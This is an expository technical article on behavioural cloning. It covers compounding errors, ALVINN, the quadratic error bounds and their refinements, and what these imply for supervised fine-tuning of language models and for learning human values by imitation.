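# Why behavioural cloning from human demonstrations is hard, and what that implies for learning human values by imitation

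## Behavioural cloning and the idea of learning values by imitation

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to do a task by having it predict what a human did. A person performs the task while a computer records each situation and the action the person took in it. A learning algorithm fits a model to those pairs. The trained model then acts without the person's help, taking the action it predicts the person would have taken in each new situation. During training, it gets no further input from the person and never acts in the world. Engineers have used the method for driving since the late 1980s, when the neural network ALVINN learned to steer a van from a human's example. AI developers now use it as a standard step in training chatbots.

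Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It is also unreliable in ways that are not obvious from the procedure. These failures matter outside robotics because one way to give an AI system human values would be to have it copy people who hold them.

### Terms

Suppose a person drives along a country road while a computer logs the drive. The driver is the *expert*, which in this field just means whoever or whatever the learner imitates. The expert is usually human, but in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) also include existing control programs, historical data and mixtures of several experts.

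A *state* is everything about the learner's situation that affects what happens next. For the car, it would include the car's position in the lane, its heading and speed, and the positions of other vehicles. Someone who knew the state could predict where a given turn of the wheel would take the car without knowing how it got there. A single camera frame doesn't capture the full state because it shows where the car is but not how fast it is going, so engineers often give the learner several recent frames at once.

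The *action* is what the driver does in a state, here the angle of the steering wheel. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The driver has a policy too, but nobody, including the driver, can observe it directly, so we can only collect samples of it. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of consecutive decisions. At ten steering decisions a second, a ten-minute drive has a horizon of 6,000. A *demonstration* is the log of one such drive, with the state and action at each decision.

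Accounts differ on how good the expert has to be. According to Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, let the expert be any policy and measure the learner by how far it falls short of that policy. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the training procedure is the same for a good driver and a bad one, and optimality matters only if the copy should drive well as well as faithfully. The difference between a faithful copy and a good one matters a great deal when copying a person's values.

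### The cloning objective

Before training, the algorithm breaks the demonstrations up into separate pairs of state and action. Twenty ten-minute drives give M = 120,000 pairs. The algorithm then looks for the policy whose actions lie closest, on average, to the driver's:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, \pi_\theta(s_j)\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is a recorded state, $a_j$ is what the driver did in it, and $\pi_\theta(s_j)$ is the learner's output for the same state. The parameters $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers in the learner's model, and a neural network may have billions of them. The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $\pi_\theta(s_j)$ and $a_j$.

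For a quantity like a steering angle, a common loss is the squared difference. If the driver turned the wheel by 2 degrees and the learner outputs 5, the loss is 9. For a choice among a few separate options, such as left, straight on and right, the learner gives each option a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the driver's choice. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training repeatedly takes a small random batch of pairs and nudges $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.

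The formula has no term for consequences, so a three-degree steering error counts the same on an empty straight as beside a cyclist. It also has no term for what the driver was trying to achieve, and it ignores the order of events, since the sum is the same whatever order the pairs come in. Every $s_j$ is a state that the driver reached, so the formula leaves out the states that the learner would reach by its own steering.

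### Two neighbouring methods

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each state. The learner tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over the whole sequence, so it accounts for the later effects of its actions. But somebody has to write the reward function, and the learner has to explore, which on a public road means learning that some actions are dangerous by trying them.

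Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner can then use the reward function to work out its own policy instead of copying the expert's actions. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A behavioural clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, and it can fail at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that looks for the reward might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it could apply that preference in a district it has never seen. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and real drivers are not optimal, so the learner also has to separate their mistakes from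 their preferences.

### Language models as clones

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It first learns to do this from an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually apply *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model on a curated set of prompts, each paired with an example of a good response. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), SFT is widely used as the first stage in making a model behave as its developers want, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

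SFT is behavioural cloning under another name, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it in just those terms. The correspondence, which *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) gives in full, goes piece by piece. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. The road and the car shrink to a trivial rule: append the chosen token to the text, and the longer text is the new state. The horizon is the length of the response. For a prompt x and an example response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

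$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

The left side is the usual way to write the SFT loss. The right side is the logarithmic cloning loss from the driving example, with one term for each decision. The two are equal because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

The expert in this case is whoever wrote the response. That used to suggest a person, but people are slow and expensive. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, lists the successful work of stronger models, which weaker models then imitate, as a main source of such training data. A model trained this way copies humans only indirectly, at best. It also faces the car's central difficulty, because in training it always continues the expert's tokens, but in use it has to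 continue its own.

### Why imitation appeals

Learning values by imitation avoids the need to write them down, which is hard even for driving. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses driving as its example of a task where it may be difficult to state exactly how to trade off different goals. A good driver balances speed against following distance, choice of lane and distance from the kerb. Hardly any driver could say how much weight each should get, yet every driver makes these trade-offs many times a minute. A list of what people care about in life would be far longer, and people would disagree about it.

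A rough attempt at such a list is risky because, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, a learner that maximises a written reward can exploit it in ways its designers did not want. For example, a car with a large reward for keeping its distance from other vehicles might never join a motorway. A demonstration avoids this problem because the learner sees the driver join the motorway.

These considerations made imitation a natural starting point for people who worry about what advanced AI will do. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) reports that work on aligning AI with human values had by then relied largely on learning from observation and other forms of imitation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that favours a different method, states the case for imitation: "An agent imitating aligned human behavior sufficiently well should be aligned as well." Here,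 "aligned" means acting as the user intends.

The sentence has two conditions. The human behaviour has to be of the right kind, and drivers speed, lose their tempers and look at their phones. The imitation also has to be good enough, but the formula for cloning measures this only on the states in the log. In the short essay *How common is imitation?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) argued that the difficulty with scaling up imitation is that it may stop working and give way to other methods, not that it will become dangerous. This is more reassuring about imitation than about the methods that would replace it.

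### Actions, judgements and preferences

"Learning values by imitation" can mean copying a person's *actions*, their *judgements* about cases, or the *preferences* behind both. A driver who brakes at an amber light is performing an action. If the same driver watches a film of another car running the light and says whether that was acceptable, the answer is a judgement. The preference behind both is how much delay the driver would accept to avoid a given amount of risk, and whose risk counts.

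A person's actions, judgements and values can differ. Someone who condemns tailgating may still tailgate when late for work. A clone of that driver's actions will tailgate, while a model of the driver's judgements will condemn it. We can't tell from either one what the driver cares about, because the tailgating might be a lapse or the condemnation might be insincere.

Actions are the easiest of the three to use, because a policy trained on them can act at once. But they have to come from someone who can do the task, and some values hardly show up in them. *Learning Norms from Stories* notes that people find it hard to demonstrate values that consist in *not* doing something. For example, a driving log in which no ambulance is blocked could come from a driver who would never block one or from a driver who never encountered one.

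Judgements are easier to collect than demonstrations. A passenger who cannot drive can still say that the ride was frightening, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argues for feedback partly because non-experts can often give it. Predicting judgements is also imitation, although people seldom call it that. Christiano observed that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, and that translation systems copy translators. A model of judgements can score driving actions, but something else has to propose them. The scorer is now often a *reward model*, which predicts which outputs people would judge better. Developers use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's outputs.

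Preferences would be the most useful of the three. A system that knew why the driver brakes at amber would have some idea what to do at a level crossing, even if no log contained one. But preferences are also the furthest from the data, because nobody can record them directly and people are often unaware of many of their own. Inferring them from actions can also be roundabout. In an example from the same research agenda, a person who wants coffee every morning at eight can tell the machine so in one sentence, or can make coffee at eight several days in a row and let the machine infer the preference.

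### The assumption that acting breaks

Ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers, usually assumes that its examples are *independent and identically distributed*. Independent means that knowing one example doesn't help you predict the next. Identically distributed means that all the examples, including those the model meets after training, come from the same source. This second assumption justifies expecting few errors in use after seeing few errors in a test. A program that reads postcodes on envelopes fits these assumptions fairly well, because misreading one envelope doesn't change which envelope comes next.

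Driving logs don't fit the independence assumption well, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. The logarithmic loss still treats them as unrelated. Santana notes that training on small random batches makes the correlations less pronounced, but they still do some harm. For the basic form of cloning, which counts mismatches, the guarantee improves with the number of drives and not with their length, so the 120,000 pairs count as only twenty examples. This is true even though, as Foster and colleagues point out, a longer demonstration holds more information and so might be expected to lower the error.

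The second part fails as soon as the learner takes the wheel, because its own actions help to decide what it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set the two objectives side by side. Write $d_{\pi}$ for the mix of states that a policy $\pi$ meets over T steps, $\pi^{*}$ for the expert's policy, and $\ell(s, \pi)$ for the mismatch between $\pi$ and the expert in state s. Cloning solves the first problem below, and what one wants is a solution to the second:

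$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^{*}}}\, \ell(s, \pi) \qquad\qquad \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\, \ell(s, \pi)$$

The left-hand problem averages the mismatch over the expert's states, and the right-hand problem averages it over the learner's. The right-hand problem is harder to optimise because changing the policy changes both its actions and the states on which it has to do well. The learner's state distribution, $d_{\pi}$, also can't be computed in advance without a model of how the car and the road respond, and the only way to sample from it is to let the learner drive.

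If the learner drifts half a metre towards the verge, the log has no example of steering back, because the driver never drifted that way. The learner has to guess from dissimilar cases, and a bad guess takes it further out, where the log is even less help. A difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it meets in use is called *distribution shift*. The cause is often external, as when a car trained in summer has to drive in snow, but a clone's own actions cause it even if the road and the weather never change. Demonstrating every situation in advance would solve the problem, but Osa and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, consider that infeasible even for problems of modest size.

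The total error depends on the horizon T, the number of decisions in a drive. Let ε be the *per-step error*, the rate at which the learner differs from the expert on states the expert visited. If errors did not affect later inputs, the learner would make about Tε errors in a drive. Because errors do affect later inputs, Ross and colleagues put the worst case at T²ε.

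## How small errors grow over a sequence of decisions

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on a person's driving (*ALVINN*, 1988). Each picture was paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through the set, the network came within two units of the correct turn, on a scale of 45, for about 90% of new simulated pictures. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

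The simulated pictures showed roads from many positions and angles, including the view from a van that had strayed. But they took about six hours of computing to make, and a network trained on gentle simulated curves did badly on a sharp real one. Pomerleau therefore replaced them with human driving in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). A person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned, by behavioural cloning, to predict the person's steering from the camera image.

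Unlike the simulated pictures, the human driving included no examples of recovering from a mistake, because the driver kept to the middle of the road. Pomerleau had warned in 1988 that the network would need such examples as well as examples of accurate driving.

To fix this, he used software to generate the missing cases. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. The software moved nearby parts of the picture further than distant parts to keep the perspective right, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to allow for each shift. Each frame now gave fifteen training examples, fourteen of which showed a van that needed to correct its course. With this training, ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the Navlab's top speed, including on stretches of road that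 were new to it.

Pomerleau calculated the corrections in the fourteen extra examples without anyone demonstrating how to steer back from 1.75 metres out. He could do this because the geometry of a road is simple and he knew in advance that sideways drift was the error to prepare for. Shifting the picture won't produce the correction a van needs when it reaches a junction in the wrong lane.

### The quadratic bound

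Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this kind of gap can do. Suppose that each decision carries a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road and 0 if it is on it. Write J(π) for the total cost that a policy π can expect over T decisions, and J(π*) for the expert's total. The per-step error ε is again the one on the expert's states, averaged over the T decisions. Their result is

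$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

A short proof follows an argument from *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010), published at about the same time. Two identical cars can illustrate it, one driven by the expert and the other by the clone. They start in the same place and meet the same traffic, gusts of wind and other chance events.

1. As long as the clone chooses the expert's actions, the two cars are in the same state. They part at the first decision on which the clone differs, and they are still in one of the expert's states when that happens.
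2. The chance that an event happens at least once in T attempts is no more than the sum of its chances on each attempt. The clone's chance of differing from the expert averages ε per decision, so the chance that the cars ever part is at most Tε.
3. If the cars never part, their costs are equal. If they do part, the clone's drive can cost at most T more than the expert's, because no decision costs more than 1.
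4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later decisions that the mistake can spoil. Step 3 is the pessimistic one, because it allows for the clone getting every decision wrong once the cars separate. We can't rule this out with cloning, since the clone may never return to one of the expert's states.

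Ross and Bagnell assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. People don't. If a driver sometimes brakes early and sometimes late, even a perfect copy would often differ from the driver on a particular occasion. Syed and Schapire drop the assumption, but their guarantee for an arbitrary expert has 2√ε in place of the error rate ε. For an error rate of one in ten thousand, that makes the bound on the loss 200 times as large.

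### Working out the damage

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the clone matches the expert on 99% of the expert's states and makes 100 decisions per drive. If one mistake did not make later ones more likely, we would expect one mistake per drive. The bound T²ε is 100 mistakes, one for every decision in the drive, so it does not rule out any outcome.

A clone that agrees with the expert 99% of the time can fail completely. Suppose a drive involves a hundred decisions, and the first is at a fork where the expert always goes left. The road to the right is a motorway with no exits for the rest of the drive. The clone always goes right at the fork, but would match the expert at every later decision on the left-hand road. It makes only one error in a hundred decisions when tested on the expert's states, but when it drives itself, it spends the whole drive on the wrong road.

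Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, use a similarly structured example, in which the learner moves from a starting state to one of two others and stays there. They consider tasks with no fixed end, where later rewards count for less. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the effective horizon is 100 steps. They prove that the worst-case loss must grow with the square of the effective horizon, so no proof could remove the quadratic term. Ross and colleagues cite a fixed-horizon example in which the learner's total cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. If the expert's cost is zero, this equals the bound exactly.

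The fork is an extreme case because all the clone's error sits in the one decision that matters most. Suppose instead that the clone has the same 1% chance of a mistake at every step, and that after its first mistake it gets every remaining step wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this case to explain the quadratic growth. The first mistake falls on step t if the clone gets t − 1 steps right and then slips, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). It costs the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. The expected number of wrong steps is

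$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;=\; T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^{T}\right]}{\varepsilon}$$

For our numbers, this is about 37 steps. Roughly 63% of drives contain a mistake, and those drives lose 59 steps on average.

Later mistakes can also undo earlier ones. Matti Kääriäinen gave an example of this in 2006, in a setting where a program predicts a sequence of labels and uses its previous label to predict the next. In training it receives the correct previous label, and in use it has only its own. As Ross and colleagues report the result, a program with error rate ε in training can expect this many mistakes over T labels:

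$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

The formula describes, for instance, a program that tracks whether a lamp is on from a record of switch presses. If it misses one press, its answers are wrong until a second slip makes them right again. Its answer at step t is wrong whenever it has made an odd number of slips so far, which has probability [1 − (1 − 2ε)^t]/2. Adding this up over all T steps gives the formula above. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the expected number of wrong answers is about 29.

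The machine learning researcher John Langford discussed the problem in a blog post, *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, where a commenter, evidently Kääriäinen, explained how the number of mistakes grows with T. While T is small compared with 1/ε, the number is close to T²ε/2. For long sequences the slips increasingly cancel one another, and the total approaches T/2, which is no better than tossing a coin for each label.

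| What a mistake does | Wrong steps in 100, ε = 0.01 | Wrong steps in 100, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils only its own step | 1 | 0.1 |
| Inverts later answers until the next mistake | 29 | 4.7 |
| Spoils every later step | 37 | 4.9 |
| Spoils every step, with all errors at the first decision | 100 | 10 |

In the right-hand column, mistakes are rare enough that a drive seldom contains two, so it hardly matters whether a second mistake would cancel the first, and both middle rows are close to half the bound. The growth with the horizon is also clearer at this lower error rate. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, doubling the drive to 200 decisions nearly quadruples the expected number of wrong steps, from 4.9 to 18.8.

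### Recoverability

In the fork example, the expert could not have repaired the mistake either. On an ordinary road, an expert who took the wheel after the clone had drifted half a metre would be back in the middle of the lane within a second or two. Ross and colleagues express this difference as a number, u, which later work calls *recoverability*. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of the rest of the drive if the car takes action a in state s and the expert makes every decision after that. Then u is any number that satisfies

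$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,\pi^{*}(s)) \;\le\; u$$

for every action, and for every state that the learner reaches. It caps what one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. (Despite the name, a high u means that recovery is hard.) On the motorway u is as large as the number of decisions left. For the drifting car it may be two or three. If the cost only counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, because the expert will not disagree with the expert later on.

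Now suppose that the learner's error rate is ε′ when measured on *its own* states, the ones it reaches by its own driving. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^{*}) + uT\varepsilon'$$

The proof works like a relay. Let π₁:ₜ stand for a drive in which the clone makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. With t = 0 the expert drives all the way, and with t = T the clone does. The gap between the clone's cost and the expert's is the sum of the changes as the handover moves back one decision at a time:

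$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{*})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right]$$

A drive with a handover after decision 39 and one with a handover after decision 40 differ only in who makes decision 40. In both, the clone makes the first 39 decisions, so decision 40 comes in a state that the clone has driven to, and the expert makes every decision from 41 on. If the clone and the expert would make the same choice at decision 40, the two drives have the same total cost. If not, the clone's choice adds at most u. Each bracket in the sum is therefore at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step. Those chances add up to Tε′, so the whole sum is at most uTε′.

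With u = 3, ε′ = 0.01 and T = 100, the clone loses at most three steps per drive to its mistakes. But even in a forgiving environment, the theorem needs a small ε′, while cloning makes ε small. The argument with the two cars shows how much larger ε′ can be. The cars diverge with probability up to Tε, and after that the clone may be wrong in every state it reaches, so ε′ can be as high as Tε. Substituting this into the second bound with u = 1 gives T²ε again.

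A clone can therefore keep making mistakes even where an expert could recover at any moment. In the example with 37 wrong steps, suppose the car is merely in an unfamiliar part of the lane and the cost counts disagreements. Then u is 1, but the clone goes on making mistakes because its data never showed it how to get back. For tasks like this, it helps to train on states the learner itself has reached, as DAgger does by asking the expert what to do there. But where a mistake is as hard to undo as the wrong turn onto the motorway, asking the expert afterwards is too late. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, methods that can query the expert during training do no better than cloning.

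### Why a low held-out loss is weak evidence

Engineers usually test a trained model on *held-out* data, examples they kept back from training. If the model does much worse on these, it has probably memorised its training examples instead of learning a general rule. For a clone, the held-out examples also come from the expert's drives, so the test estimates ε but does not directly measure ε′.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple linear model that learned to predict a human player's steering in a racing video game from pictures of the screen. Its predictions were adequate, and its error on held-out frames was close to its training error, so nothing was wrong by the usual standards of supervised learning. But when the model took control, the car soon left the road, and it kept doing so several times a lap.

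Two clones can also have the same held-out loss and drive very differently. Suppose both disagree with the expert on 1% of the expert's states. A clone that makes small slips on straight road and always steers back at once loses about one step in a hundred, while one that always takes the motorway loses all hundred. Held-out data from the expert's drives can't distinguish them unless somebody checks where the errors occur and knows what each would lead to. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes "on-expert error", measured on the expert's states, from "trajectory error", measured when the learner is in control. Both that paper and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) find that, for continuous actions such as steering angles, trajectory error can exceed on-expert error by a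 factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

The quadratic bound guarantees good performance only if the held-out error is tiny. The ten-minute drive from the earlier example has T = 6,000, so to guarantee no more than one extra bad decision, ε would have to be at most 1 in 36 million, or one disagreement in a thousand hours of driving. Confirming such a rate would take several thousand hours of held-out demonstrations. If errors did not carry over to later decisions, one disagreement every ten minutes would be low enough.

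These figures are for the worst case, and real roads are usually less demanding. Bagnell recommends reading T as how long a mistake can keep doing damage, which may be much shorter than the task. If the car were always back on course within fifty decisions, or five seconds, the requirement would loosen to roughly one disagreement in eight hours. But whether the car recovers depends on what the clone does off course, which the held-out data doesn't show.

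### Why more of the same data may not help

If the clone's errors come from having too few examples, more demonstrations lower ε and therefore the bound. But Bagnell reports that in the racing game the clone kept leaving the track several times a lap, however much training data it had.

This happens partly because the demonstrations contain few examples of the car off its line. Suppose one frame in ten thousand shows the car half a metre off. The twenty ten-minute drives from the earlier example, with 120,000 frames in total, would contain twelve such frames. A clone that got all twelve wrong would add only 0.0001 to its average error, so training would do very little to correct those mistakes. Another twenty drives would add twelve more of these frames, but the proportion would stay the same. A better driver would produce even fewer, so the most skilful demonstrations can be the least informative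 about recovery. A driver who wandered about the lane would demonstrate more recoveries, but the clone would also learn to wander.

A limit on the model can have the same effect. Bagnell points out that the learner may be unable to represent any policy that handles every possible input, even with data on all of them. Training then produces a compromise that does well on average over the examples it has. If nearly all of those show the car in the middle of the road, more data of the same kind doesn't change the compromise.

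ALVINN learned while a person drove, and Pomerleau expected that a long straight stretch would make the network forget what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead everywhere. So he kept a working set of 200 images, in which the fifteen versions of each new camera frame replaced fifteen old images. Ten of these were the images on which the network already had the lowest error, mostly stretches of easy road. The program picked the other five at random, so that images from moments when the driver had steered the wrong way would not build up in the set.

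## When the growth is mild and when it is exponential

T²ε is an upper bound on a clone's loss, and many clones lose far less. The actual loss depends on whether the clone could in principle copy the expert perfectly, whether the demonstrations cover the states it will reach, and whether its actions are discrete choices, like left or right, or continuous quantities, like a steering angle. Errors can grow exponentially when the actions are continuous.

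### Three regimes

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) sort imitation problems into three regimes called easy, Goldilocks and hard. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so any remaining difficulty comes from acting and not from a shortage of data.

In the easy regime the expert is *realizable*, meaning some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert's policy exactly. With enough data, training finds that setting, so the per-step error ε falls to zero, and so does T²ε, however long the drive. The practical advice is to collect a lot of data and use a large model.

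In the hard regime, no setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert, and the learner will reach some states that the expert never visits. For example, the driver may use the mirrors while the learner has only a forward camera, so the learner will still make some errors no matter how much data it gets. If one of those errors takes the car somewhere the driver never went, the loss can be as large as T²ε, and avoiding this requires further help from the expert.

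The Goldilocks regime lies in between. The learner still can't match the expert, but the expert does visit every state the learner will reach, if only rarely. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the learner is in a state and how often the expert is. The learner's error rate on its own states, ε′, can't exceed Cε, because no state counts more than C times as heavily as it did in the demonstrations. Substituting this into the recoverability bound uTε′ gives

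$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^{*}) + \min\left(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^{2}\varepsilon\right)$$

Suppose the driver is half a metre off line in one frame in 10,000, the clone is that far off in one frame in 100, and no other state has a higher ratio of clone frequency to driver frequency. Then C is 100. If one wrong action loses at most three steps, Cu is 300, and on a drive of 6,000 decisions the bound is one-twentieth of T²ε.

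Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime, but the standard imitation learning benchmarks fall outside it. When they ran plain behavioural cloning on benchmarks from recent papers, it did very well, because the expert in those benchmarks is realizable. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence that a method can cope with compounding errors.

### Counting drives instead of decisions

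In practice we have a limited number of demonstrations, n, so we also need to know how the loss depends on n. Foster and colleagues found that for discrete actions, the loss can depend on the horizon much less than people had thought.

Let p be the chance that the clone and the expert differ at least once in a drive. In the argument with the two cars, the clone's extra cost was at most p times the maximum cost of a drive, and one factor of T came from replacing p with its upper bound, Tε. We can avoid this step by estimating p directly.

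Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that the learner chooses from K candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Training discards every candidate that contradicts a demonstration. A candidate that would differ from the expert on 10% of drives has a chance of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, of surviving a hundred demonstrations. More generally, after n demonstrations, the chance that any candidate with p above log(K/δ)/n survives is at most δ. If R is the most that a whole drive can cost, then with probability at least 1 − δ

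$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{*}) \;\le\; R\cdot\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}$$

With a thousand candidates, a thousand demonstrations and 95% confidence, the fraction on the right is about 1%. It doesn't depend on the horizon T, so T can matter only through R. With *sparse reward*, we score a drive once, for example by whether the car arrived. Then R = 1, and the clone fails on at most an extra 1% of drives, whether they involve 100 decisions or 6,000. With *dense reward*, each decision can change the score by up to 1, so R = T and the bound grows linearly, from one extra bad decision in a drive of 100 to sixty in a drive of 6,000.

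This is compatible with the T²ε bound, which still holds for any given clone. The result rules out the worst clones, because training would not have produced them. A clone that turns right at the fork contradicts the first demonstration. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* makes the same point about the example Ross and Bagnell used to show their bound was tight. In that example, one demonstration is enough for cloning to match the expert perfectly.

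The argument above assumes that the clone has no mismatches on the training data. If training stops slightly short of that, the shortfall can be multiplied by T. Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound, with a larger constant, for clones trained with the logarithmic loss, where a small shortfall in training increases the error only in proportion. They also extend the result from a finite list of candidates to models with continuous parameters.

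Mild growth depends mainly on two conditions. The first is realizability, which means that one of the candidate policies matches the expert. If even the best candidate mismatches the expert at some fixed rate per decision, cloning by counting mismatches can lose RT times that rate, which is quadratic again when reward is dense. The second condition is that the learner uses one policy for the whole drive. If it had to learn a separate rule for each of the T decisions, with k candidates for each, there would be kᵀ candidates, and the logarithm of that number, T log k, brings back the factor of T. Nearly all practical systems use a single network throughout, so the second condition usually holds.

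### Why asking the expert may not help

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* studies the case with separate rules, where the learner keeps a separate table entry for every state at every step, and what it learns about one entry doesn't carry over to any other. For a task with |S| states, the paper proves that every method has a worst case in which it loses about |S|T²/n. This holds even if the learner can act for n drives and ask the expert what to do at every state it meets, instead of receiving n finished demonstrations.

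*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains where the square comes from. After n drives, the chance of meeting a state at a given step that no earlier drive covered is up to about |S|/n. In such a state the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, so it has to guess. By step t, the chance that it has guessed wrong is about |S|t/n. In the worst case it can't recover, so every later step goes wrong too. Adding up |S|t/n over all T steps gives a total proportional to |S|T²/n.

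Asking the expert questions doesn't change this, because the learner can ask only about states it reaches while the expert is available, and some states will still be new when it acts alone. Cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is consistent, so questions can't improve on it in the worst case. They can help on easier problems where mistakes can be undone.

Knowing where each action leads, for instance from an accurate simulator, does help. The learner can then copy the expert exactly wherever it has seen the expert act, and elsewhere plan a route so that, overall, it visits each state about as often as the expert does. A driver who understands steering can get back on the road after leaving it, even without having watched anyone do so. This knowledge lowers the rate from T² to T^(3/2), and Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general if there are at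 least three states. Knowing that the expert is optimal also becomes useful, whereas it makes no difference to the worst case when the learner doesn't know the dynamics. For tasks with three states and a reward only at the end, they give a method whose loss is roughly 1/n, with almost no dependence on the horizon.

### Experts who vary

If the expert acts differently in the same situation, as people do, the learner can't discard a candidate policy because one demonstration contradicts it. It has to estimate probabilities, and its estimates improve only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss may take four times as many.

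How much this matters depends on whether the expert's variation has consequences. The main term in Foster and colleagues' bound is √(σ² log(K/δ)/n). To calculate σ², we find the difference, at each decision, between the expected total cost after the expert's chosen action and its average over the expert's possible choices. We then square that difference, average it over drives, and sum over all T decisions. The result is small for a driver who brakes a little earlier on some days than on others, and large for one who tosses a coin between the motorway and a road that floods.

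With dense reward, σ² can be as large as T². In that case, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total loss grows with the square of the horizon. No method can avoid this in general, even one that can query the expert. If no single action can change the expected cost by more than a fixed amount, σ² grows only in proportion to T.

The table gives these rates for dense reward, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column shows the factor by which the number of demonstrations must increase to keep the total loss the same when a drive doubles in length.

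| Expert and learner | Loss grows like | Demonstrations for twice the length |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent expert, one policy for all steps | T/n | 2 times |
| Consistent expert, separate rule for each step | T²/n | 4 times |
| Separate rules, but the learner knows where actions lead | T^(3/2)/n | 2.8 times |
| Varying expert, one policy for all steps | T/√n | 4 times |
| Varying expert, no single choice matters much | √(T/n) | 2 times |

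### Walking and shooting for longer

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction for sparse reward on tasks they could lengthen without making them harder. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right by moving its joints. In the Atari game BeamRider, the player has nine actions and gains points by destroying enemies. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and always took their preferred action. The clones started from random parameters but had the same architecture as the experts, so the expert was realizable by design.

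The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the reward to keep the expert's total the same. In Walker2d the clone's shortfall hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider it shrank a little, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. In a third task, where a car had to change lanes to avoid obstacles, the clone did slightly worse with longer drives. Measurements of the expert network suggested that the policy had become more complicated, which is consistent with the theory.

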